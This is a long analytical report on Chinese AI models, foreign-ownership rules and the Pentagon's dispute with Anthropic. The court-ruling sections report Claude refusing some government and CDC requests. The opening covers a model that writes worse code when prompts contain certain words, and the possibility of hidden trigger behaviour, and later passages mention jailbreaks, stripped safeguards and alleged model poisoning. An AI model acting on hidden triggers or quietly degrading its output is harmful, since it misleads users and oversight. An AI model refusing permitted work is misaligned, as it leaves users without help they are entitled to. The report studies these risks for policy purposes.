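CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately taught the model to write bad code for Tibetans. It suggested that training the model to follow the party line had given certain words negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. That explanation is plausible, but the study did not prove it. Testing one developer's models also can't show whether Kimi or GLM behaves the same way. Buyers have reason to care whether or not the effect was deliberate, because an engineer who checked R1 with ordinary requests would have measured the 19 percent rate and missed the higher rate on requests containing those words.

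### What changes when the model runs on American servers

CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of R1, and CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so the faults they found are in the models themselves. Moving a model to a server in Virginia removes some other risks, but not these faults.

| Risk | Where it comes from | Effect of running a downloaded copy in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing demands users' prompts | Chinese ownership and storage in China | Removed, if the software around the model sends nothing to China |
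| The developer changes or withdraws the service | Dependence on the developer | Removed for that copy, but not for future versions |
| Answers that follow the party line | Chinese law, through training | Remains unless someone retrains the model |
| Hijacking and jailbreaks | Weak safeguards | Remains, though the operator can add filters |
| Someone strips out the safeguards | Open weights, from any country | Remains |

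Censorship comes partly from the app and partly from the model. DeepSeek's service automatically filters some answers, but a downloaded copy of the model doesn't include that filter. The copy still has the bias from training, which a skilled company can reduce. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did this in February 2025 by retraining R1 on about 40,000 prompts about subjects that Beijing censors, and released the result for anyone to use.

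The DHS order doesn't make this distinction. It covers third-party products built with DeepSeek, so an agency would seemingly need an exception even for a retrained copy on a government server with no connection to China. Data going to China would not be a concern with such a copy, but hidden behaviour might be. Nobody can read a model's parameters the way a programmer reads code, and a developer could in principle train a model to misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase. CrowdStrike found a harmful trigger that probably nobody had intended, which makes a deliberate one less far-fetched. An agency with plenty of American alternatives can reasonably decide not to take the risk.

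The choice is harder for private companies, because Chinese models are cheap and good. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the China committee, requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. Much of this use is hard to trace, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. The committees compared the problem with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace, although physical equipment is easier to find.

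The committees also warned about depending on Chinese developers. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. The risk is limited for a company that has already downloaded the model it needs.

Bans on use do little to stop people who want a model with weak safeguards. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, someone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committee also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. South Korea had restricted DeepSeek on government computers more than a year and a half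 earlier.

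## Companies with mixed nationality: TikTok, Manus, G42 and Anthropic's ownership rule

DeepSeek has Chinese offices, Chinese owners and Chinese managers, so it counts as foreign under almost any test. Other companies are harder to classify. TikTok's American operating company had a California headquarters and a Chinese parent. Manus, a startup with Chinese founders, moved to Singapore and then sold itself to Meta. G42, an Abu Dhabi company close to the Emirati state, gave up its Chinese investments to get American technology. Governments had to decide which of these ties mattered, and so did Anthropic when it wrote an ownership rule for its customers.

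### Why the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law

TikTok picks videos for each user with an AI recommendation algorithm that its parent, ByteDance, developed in China. The 2024 act names TikTok, so the ban applied to the company whether or not it met the act's general test of foreign adversary control. The test mattered when ByteDance tried to avoid the ban through a sale.

TikTok and a group of its users argued that the act violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected their challenge in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the ban was due to start. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, since closing an app with 170 million American users would limit what they could post and watch. It then had to decide how strictly to review the act.

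American courts are strictest with laws that target speech for its message. The justices found that this act did not, because Congress wanted to keep Americans' data from China regardless of the videos' content, and TikTok could not avoid the ban by changing its videos. They therefore applied a more lenient standard, which required the law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

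The evidence showed that TikTok could collect users' locations, private messages and phone contacts, and that Chinese law required ByteDance to help with intelligence work. TikTok replied that Beijing was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to gather intelligence. The Supreme Court deferred to Congress's prediction that China could use ByteDance in this way, even if it had not yet done so. The Court also held that Congress did not have to choose a milder remedy, such as the security agreement ByteDance had spent two years negotiating with officials.

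The government also argued that China could secretly change what Americans saw on TikTok. The Court did not rely on this argument because it concluded that Congress would have passed the act over data collection alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but doubted that the law was neutral about content. He was glad that his colleagues had left the argument aside, and wrote that what the government calls covert manipulation may be "editorial discretion" to someone else.

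The Court stressed that its holding was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. Its reasoning would give some support to a law against DeepSeek's app, which, like TikTok, sends Americans' data to China, though from far fewer people. It would give much less support to a ban on DeepSeek's downloadable models, because running a copy sends no data to the company.

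### TikTok's new owners and its algorithm

A sale lifts the ban only if the President finds that it ends control by a foreign adversary and rules out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former owner. The first finding depends partly on the act's 20 percent ownership threshold. A company below the threshold still counts as adversary-controlled if it takes direction from someone based in an adversary country, or from another company that is over the threshold.

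The ban took effect on January 19, 2025, but President Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce it. The act allows only one extension, of up to 90 days. That September, Trump found in *Executive Order 14352* (2025) that a planned joint venture met both conditions.

The venture opened in January 2026. The software company Oracle, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX are its managing investors, with 15 percent each. According to DW, other new investors have 5 percent, affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors have 30.1 percent, and ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* names no other Chinese investor. The act adds Chinese stakes together, so another 0.1 percent in Chinese hands would put the venture back at the threshold.

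Who controls the algorithm is less clear. Trump's order puts it under the venture's control, and Silver Lake says the venture will retrain, test and update it on American users' data in Oracle's cloud. But Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that ByteDance still owns the underlying technology and licenses it to the venture. The act forbids "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm."

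Whether a licence amounts to cooperation depends on its terms. If ByteDance handed over one copy of the code and had no further role, the venture would control the algorithm in any ordinary sense. If ByteDance keeps supplying updates, the venture's staff have to check them for hidden changes. In *Letter to TikTok USDS*, Senator Markey of Massachusetts (2026) asked the company which arrangement it had. He had opposed the 2024 act, but he considered the licence exactly the sort of relationship Congress meant to end.

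Markey also doubted that code review could work. A Justice Department official had told a court in 2024 that TikTok's software had about two billion lines of code, and that Oracle expected a review to take three years. An urgent security update would force the venture to either install ByteDance's code without checking it or leave users exposed during the review.

ByteDance also keeps part of the American business, because TikTok's global company still runs advertising, marketing and online shopping in the United States. The deal resembles Project Texas, an offer ByteDance made years earlier that included American data storage, an independent board and code inspections. According to Fortune (2026), the main difference is ownership. American officials had found ByteDance's earlier proposals inadequate, so the case for the new deal rests heavily on the change of shareholders. That change meets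 the ownership condition by a tenth of a percentage point, but it does not by itself determine who runs the algorithm.

Two shareholders in Alphabet and Meta sued in March 2026, arguing that the TikTok deal broke the law (CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*). A former employee then asked to join them. The plaintiffs' *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) alleges that ByteDance can still take Americans' data and push propaganda to them, a claim not yet proved in court. According to Foretek's *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge* (2026), the Justice Department replied that the plaintiffs had sued too late and had suffered no injury that would entitle them to sue. If the judges accept either point, they may never rule on the algorithm.

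### Whether ByteDance still owns TikTok

In 2022 Congress banned TikTok from federal devices, along with any successor from ByteDance or "an entity owned by ByteDance Limited." The White House later wanted to know whether officials could use the app again, now that ByteDance held only 19.9 percent.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel said TikTok could be used on government devices. Its *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concludes that "owned" means holding a controlling stake. It notes that people call Mark Zuckerberg the owner of Meta because his special shares give him control, but don't call every Meta shareholder an owner. It also argues that a small shareholder could not order TikTok to hand over data, which was the danger Congress had in mind. Vought's *Rescission of M-23-13* (August 2026) told agencies that "TikTok may be used on government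 devices."

Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) calls the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion a way around a law that bans TikTok by name and that Congress never repealed. The office has a fair point about ordinary usage, but its example of an owner is awkward because it treats the three managing investors as the venture's owners based on their combined 45 percent, when ByteDance holds more than any one of them. The office relies on a letter from the venture's own lawyer when it says that the venture is independent and is retraining the algorithm.

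The opinion also says that ByteDance no longer "developed" the app, because the venture is revising its most important software. Eight days after the date on the TikTok opinion, the Department of Homeland Security signed its order against DeepSeek. The order covers retrained models too. An American company that retrains a Chinese recommendation algorithm can therefore supply federal employees, while one that retrains a Chinese language model needs an exception. The cases also differ in oversight, since Oracle and the venture's staff are supposed to monitor TikTok's code continuously.

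### Manus's move to Singapore and sale to Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In the spring of 2025 the company raised $75 million in a round led by the American firm Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the move as a way to get around American limits on investing in Chinese AI companies.

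Treasury had reviewed Benchmark's investment in Manus but struggled to show that its rule applied, partly because of where the company was based. The rule also covers only investment in companies that train large models or build systems for certain sensitive uses, and Manus built its agent largely on other developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude. A company with Chinese founders and a very capable product can therefore fall outside the rule.

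Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese investor would keep a stake and that Manus would stop operating in China. The US government did not publicly object. For an American security official, the purchase was close to ideal because it moved a Chinese team's work into an American company.

Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon after Meta announced its deal to acquire Manus. In the spring of 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the deal on national security grounds. China Money Network presents the order as part of an effort to stop American companies from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property. On that view, Manus was still Chinese after registering in Singapore because its people and technology came from China.

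Meta maintained that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law," according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). It still obeyed China's order to reverse the deal, even though Manus is a Singapore company and China blocks Facebook. Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, so it had a strong commercial reason to comply.

*Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had ended its operational and data-sharing ties with the startup by June. On August 11, Manus announced that it would become independent again. It told some users to back up their work within two weeks because it had to delete data they had created since the day Meta bought it. *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), published in the state newspaper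 China Daily, calls the case a rare unwinding of a major cross-border technology deal.

The founders were back in charge by September, but the ownership was still unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talks that could make the Chinese technology company Tencent the largest shareholder. The Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, so Manus could end up with closer ties to a company the US government distrusts than it had before Meta bought it.

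Treasury's October 2026 proposal would make a similar escape to Singapore harder. Manus did most of its work there after the layoffs, so the proposal's test of main activities might not have covered it. The test of who directs management could have, if it applies to Chinese citizens, as Rhodium Group believes. The US government would then come closer to the Chinese government's view that a company's founders can make it Chinese wherever it is registered.

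### What G42 gave up for American technology

G42 is the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates. According to ThePrint, its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, and its shareholders include Silver Lake and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. American officials worried about its alleged ties to blacklisted Chinese companies and to the Chinese government.

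After talks with the US government, G42 agreed to sell its investments in China, remove Chinese hardware and stop using Huawei equipment. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The trade journal AJOT describes G42's arrangement as an unusual deal with the US government to end any cooperation with China. Microsoft (2024) says the two companies also signed a binding agreement on security and responsible AI, developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments.

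Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, explained the American interest to Fortune (2024) by saying that Gulf countries were going to buy advanced AI technology from somebody, and that he wanted to encourage them to work with Microsoft instead of Huawei. G42 gained Microsoft's software, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department also let it buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which were among the most advanced then on sale.

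G42 changed how Washington treated it by changing its conduct. A developer in Hangzhou has little chance of doing the same, because even if DeepSeek removed all the Huawei equipment from its offices, it would still have Chinese owners and a Chinese address. American officials also judged G42 mainly on its ties to a third country, China. They did not ask it to become independent of its own government, which it could hardly have done with a national security adviser as its chairman.

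There is a sensible case for this arrangement. The Emirates host American troops, are not on any American adversary list and would lose a lot if Washington cut off their chips, so their promise is more credible than a rival's. However, the arrangement only works if they keep that promise over time. Equipment and shareholdings are fairly easy to check, but it is much harder to know whether engineers in Abu Dhabi are sharing what they have learned with former Chinese partners.

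### Gulf and Chinese money in American developers

Gulf states also invest in the United States. Mubadala and G42 founded MGX in 2024, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it too. MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

US law on incoming investment does not formally favour the Gulf. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, can examine any foreign stake that gives control of an American company. If the company works on sensitive technology, the committee can also examine a smaller stake that comes with a board seat or access to technical secrets. A small passive stake usually falls outside its powers, whether the investor is from China or the Gulf.

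Under current policy, an investor's nationality affects how officials use their discretion, even when the legal test is the same. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to create a faster review for investors from allied and partner countries, on condition that those investors keep their distance from China. He also told them to use CFIUS to restrict Chinese investment in American technology, including AI.

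The Emirati investor MGX has 15 percent of the TikTok joint venture, and its chief strategy and safety officer sits on both the board and the security committee. None of that counts under the 2024 act, because the Emirates are not a foreign adversary. If a Shanghai fund had bought the same 15 percent, Chinese holdings would have reached 34.9 percent and the venture would have failed the ownership test.

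The fear that an authoritarian government will use a shareholding to obtain data or influence also applies to the Gulf funds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged this concern in a July 2025 memo to staff, which *WIRED* published. He wrote that taking Gulf money would probably enrich dictators and that he was not happy about it, but that the company needed capital to stay among the leading developers. In 2025 MGX used a digital currency from a Trump family business to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Critics in Congress argued that such dealings gave the President a personal interest in treating the Emirates well.

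A minority investor in OpenAI does not get the model's parameters and cannot give the company orders the way ByteDance could with TikTok. That is a good argument for tolerating MGX's stakes, but it applies equally to a small, passive Chinese stake. Anyone who would forbid only the Chinese stake has to rely on the difference between the Emirati and Chinese governments.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

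Anthropic already refused to sell its Claude models in China when it tightened its terms in September 2025, but Chinese companies had been getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times pointed to a growing number of such subsidiaries in Singapore.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars organisations from using the company's products, wherever they operate, if their "ownership structures subject them to control from" places where Anthropic does not offer those products. This includes any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were among the companies that stood to lose access.

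A joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned counts as Chinese under Treasury's current rule but does not meet Anthropic's ownership threshold. Treasury also counts shares that Chinese citizens hold personally, whereas Anthropic's threshold counts only shares held by companies. But Anthropic says its rule "includes" majority-owned companies, so it could still refuse a company with a smaller Chinese stake if it thought the Chinese owners had control.

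Anthropic gives three reasons for its ownership rule. Governments such as China's can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, even if their employees object. A subsidiary could build applications that end up serving a hostile military. Chinese companies could also use Claude to improve their own models through distillation and then compete with American and allied developers. The last reason is partly commercial and would apply to any rival.

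Anthropic's ownership rule is based on its list of supported countries, although Anthropic calls the governments it is concerned about "authoritarian." The company sells Claude in the United Arab Emirates, so a company wholly owned by the Emirati state can be a customer. As with Washington's treatment of G42, a government's relations with the United States matter more than whether it is authoritarian.

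Anthropic did not explain how it would check who owns its customers. It can easily investigate a large company that signs a contract in its own name, but not someone who opens an account under a false identity. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese developers came to light five months after it announced the rule. An ownership rule mostly stops companies that are honest about their owners, although it also gives Anthropic clear grounds for closing an account when it discovers who really owns the customer.

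An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Zhipu quickly offered to help Claude's customers switch to its own models, which supports the objection that such bans give Chinese developers business. There was also opposition inside Anthropic. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who left for Google DeepMind soon afterwards, said that the company's hostile statements about China were a major reason. A developer that treats Chinese ownership as a danger may find it harder to keep Chinese scientists, who make up a large share of the field.

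OpenAI also keeps its products out of China, as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes, and in 2024 it began blocking developers there from connecting to its models. Google offers its Gemini models to developers in a list of countries that leaves out mainland China. Both companies' rules depend on where the customer is. A lawyer quoted by the Daily Tribune (2025) called Anthropic's ownership rule the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company. When Anthropic announced it, a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary could lose access to Claude because of its owner and still meet OpenAI's and Google's location rules.

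### One company under eight tests

Suppose a startup in Singapore trains AI models and runs a chatbot. Its two founders are Chinese citizens who have settled in Singapore. They manage the company, own 8 percent of it and hold two of the five board seats. Investment companies in Shanghai have no board seat but own another 22 percent, which makes the startup 30 percent Chinese-owned. American and Singaporean funds own the rest.

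| Test | What counts | Is this company Chinese? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 TikTok act | At least 20 percent held by people or companies based in an adversary country | Yes, because of the Shanghai investors' 22 percent |
| Treasury's investment rule, in force | A Chinese headquarters, or Chinese holders with half the votes, board power or equity | No |
| Treasury's October 2026 proposal | Also a Chinese citizen's power to direct management | Probably, because the founders run it |
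| Affiliates rule, suspended until January 10, 2027 | At least 50 percent owned by companies on the Entity List | No, if none of its owners is listed |
| November 2026 rule on renting chips | A headquarters or ultimate parent in China | No |
| Pentagon's 1260H list | Ties to China's military or certain state programmes, and some business in the United States | Not without evidence of such ties |
| Anthropic's customer rule | Control from an unsupported region, including majority ownership by companies there | Probably not |
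| Beijing's approach to Manus | Where the people and technology came from | Probably, if the founders built the product in China |

Meeting the 2024 act's test would not by itself force a sale, and the act does not seem to cover chatbots that keep conversations private.

Small changes would alter some of these answers. If the Shanghai investors sold 3 percent of the company to the founders, the startup would fall below the 2024 act's threshold, because the founders live in Singapore. Chinese citizens and companies would still own 30 percent of it, and the same two people would still run it. If the Shanghai investors instead took over one of the other board seats, Chinese holders would have three of the five votes, and the startup would become Chinese under the Treasury rule now in force, even if no shares changed hands.

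## Anthropic: an American developer labelled a supply chain risk

Anthropic is an American-owned company based in San Francisco. It is not under foreign control, and it refuses to sell its Claude models to companies under Chinese control. The Pentagon nevertheless designated it a supply chain risk on March 3, 2026, which lets the Pentagon exclude it as a supplier. The dispute began over two limits Anthropic set on military use of Claude. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results, partly because the Pentagon relied on two statutes that define a supply chain risk differently.

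### The "all lawful uses" demand

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out a mostly undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

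National security users had their own version, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to give up those two.

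Dario Amodei explained both refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. His objection on autonomous weapons was technical, as Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

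On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who now uses the title Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers began to report on the negotiations.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency.

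Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Officials usually use that 1950 law to put government orders ahead of a company's other customers. Using it to override a supplier's terms would have been more aggressive, and Anthropic could have challenged it in court. Hegseth carried out only his other threat, to remove Claude from military systems.

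### The designation of March 3

Amodei said on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the demand. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic."

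Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk on March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

Anthropic learned of the designation by letter on March 4. Michael, who was still negotiating, emailed Amodei that day about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In its brief to the appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) says it received one of the formal determinations only on March 19, ten days after it had sued.

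### "An adversary" and "any person"

Hegseth made one designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress wrote for the Pentagon in 2010. He made another under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers federal agencies generally. The two statutes' definitions of supply chain risk are similar but differ on the points that mattered most to Anthropic.

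| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
| Finding required | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
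| Main procedural check | An explanation to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to reply, which an agency can delay if the need is urgent |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

Section 3252 applies to adversaries without requiring that they be foreign, so an American company is not automatically exempt. But the company must actually be an adversary. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements." Under § 4713, it does not help a company to show that it is American and loyal, because the statute covers "any person," which includes American companies.

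The words "any person" leave open whether § 4713 covers a supplier that openly limits what its product may be used for. Lawyers often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by looking at the items before it. Since the list in § 4713 begins with sabotage and malicious functions, "otherwise manipulate" could mean only hostile tampering. But Congress put "maliciously" in front of just one item, and a company can extract data, another item on the list, for ordinary business reasons. "Manipulate" is also a milder word than "subvert."

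Courts have had few chances to answer that question because the statute is rarely used, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. The Department of Homeland Security used another part of the same 2018 act to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, including its claim that the designation did not meet the terms of § 3252.

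She read that statute as covering secret acts such as hidden code, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly for two years. The technical evidence also went against the Pentagon. Anthropic hands over a finished model and then can't see the military's requests, change the model or shut it down. It can update the model only by supplying a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. The government offered no evidence against any of this and stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation.

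The government argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't inspect them as it would hardware. This concern is serious because testing a model can't rule out a hidden trigger. But it applies to any developer's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI.

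The only remaining claim was that officials could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that this distrust came from the company's public criticism, and she saw no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would commit sabotage. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms.

The criticism also mattered under the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government must then show that it would have done the same thing without the speech. Anthropic could point to Hegseth's post, Michael's complaint about the press, and the timing of the punishment, which came one day after Amodei's public refusal.

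The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin did not accept this, partly because the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for two years without raising a supply chain concern. The government's poisoning argument also weakened its reply, because if Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of its contract, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the danger.

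The designation also had procedural faults. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure would work, but he did not discuss any. The government conceded that he had no legal authority to order military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

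Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and said the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the President's powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles and to refuse some tasks, and Katsas noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as needed.

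Katsas and Rao read § 4713 as requiring neither a bad motive nor secrecy, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade group that filed a brief for Anthropic and opposes the ruling, but it quotes the opinion at length. The majority focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. A developer that controls its model so that customers can't use it for certain tasks fits both definitions, even if it has no ill will.

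The two courts also weighed some of the same events differently. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin thought this showed little, because the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's role in the overseas operation, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. These events are poor evidence that Anthropic would commit sabotage, but somewhat better evidence that Claude might be unavailable for an urgent task.

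Even on that question, the majority's facts do not fit the dispute perfectly. Claude's trained refusals can stop a task, but the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The majority's concern is more convincing if one expects a developer's objections to eventually influence how it trains its models.

The different statutes do not explain why the two courts disagreed over the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Lin had found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason.

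Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about notice. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's August decision that the Pentagon should have warned Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, before listing it. Five weeks after that decision, the same court did not give Anthropic, an American company, the same protection. It found it enough that the Pentagon told Anthropic promptly after acting and then let it reply. The 2018 act allows delayed notice when the need is urgent, which may explain part of the difference.

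Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote § 4713 to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certain to count as manipulating its product. At the May hearing, she had said that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

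For example, an American company might sell the Pentagon software for analysing satellite images under a contract that forbids using it to choose targets, and be able to lock the software if the Pentagon breaks that condition. The company is not an adversary under Lin's reading of § 3252, because it is hiding nothing, but it could be a supply chain risk under the majority's reading of § 4713. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary and that milder measures would not work, but judges defer heavily to such findings.

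### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon has a good argument that, even if Anthropic is loyal, the limits in its contract could delay officers in an emergency. Suppose officers are using Claude to help defend a base against missiles and need it to do something close to a limit. They could spend time working out what the contract allows, or they could ask Anthropic, but during an attack even a sympathetic answer might come too late. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits.

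Commanders have to know in advance what their equipment will do. A supplier with sincere principles can be as hard to plan around as a hostile one, and perhaps harder if it has to interpret general principles case by case. As Claude becomes more useful, more military work depends on it and a refusal could do more damage.

Another argument for the government's position is democratic. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with Trump, says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public, and that a supplier's power to withhold or alter important technology is a risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. Unlike a president who misuses surveillance, Amodei can't be voted out. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress can change it.

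Other companies build Claude into products they sell to the military, so ending Anthropic's own contract would not have fully removed Claude from military use. Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon needed the designation to remove it from those products too. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned this reason and that ordinary procurement rules already cover subcontractors. But those rules mostly exempt off-the-shelf products, so the government's concern had some basis.

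The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation in April, adding that judges are badly placed to run wartime purchasing. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the order as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict."

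### Replies to the Pentagon's case

Anthropic's supporters can accept much of this and still object to the designation, because a buyer that dislikes a seller's terms can go elsewhere. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Worry about depending on Claude was a good reason to replace it in missile defence, but it did not explain why the federal housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a company that makes army boots could not use it to answer customers' emails.

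The government's conduct is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The Pentagon told Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and Michael was trying to sign a new contract the day after the designation. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act instead, the military would have kept running Claude even though he supposedly suspected Anthropic of wanting to sabotage it.

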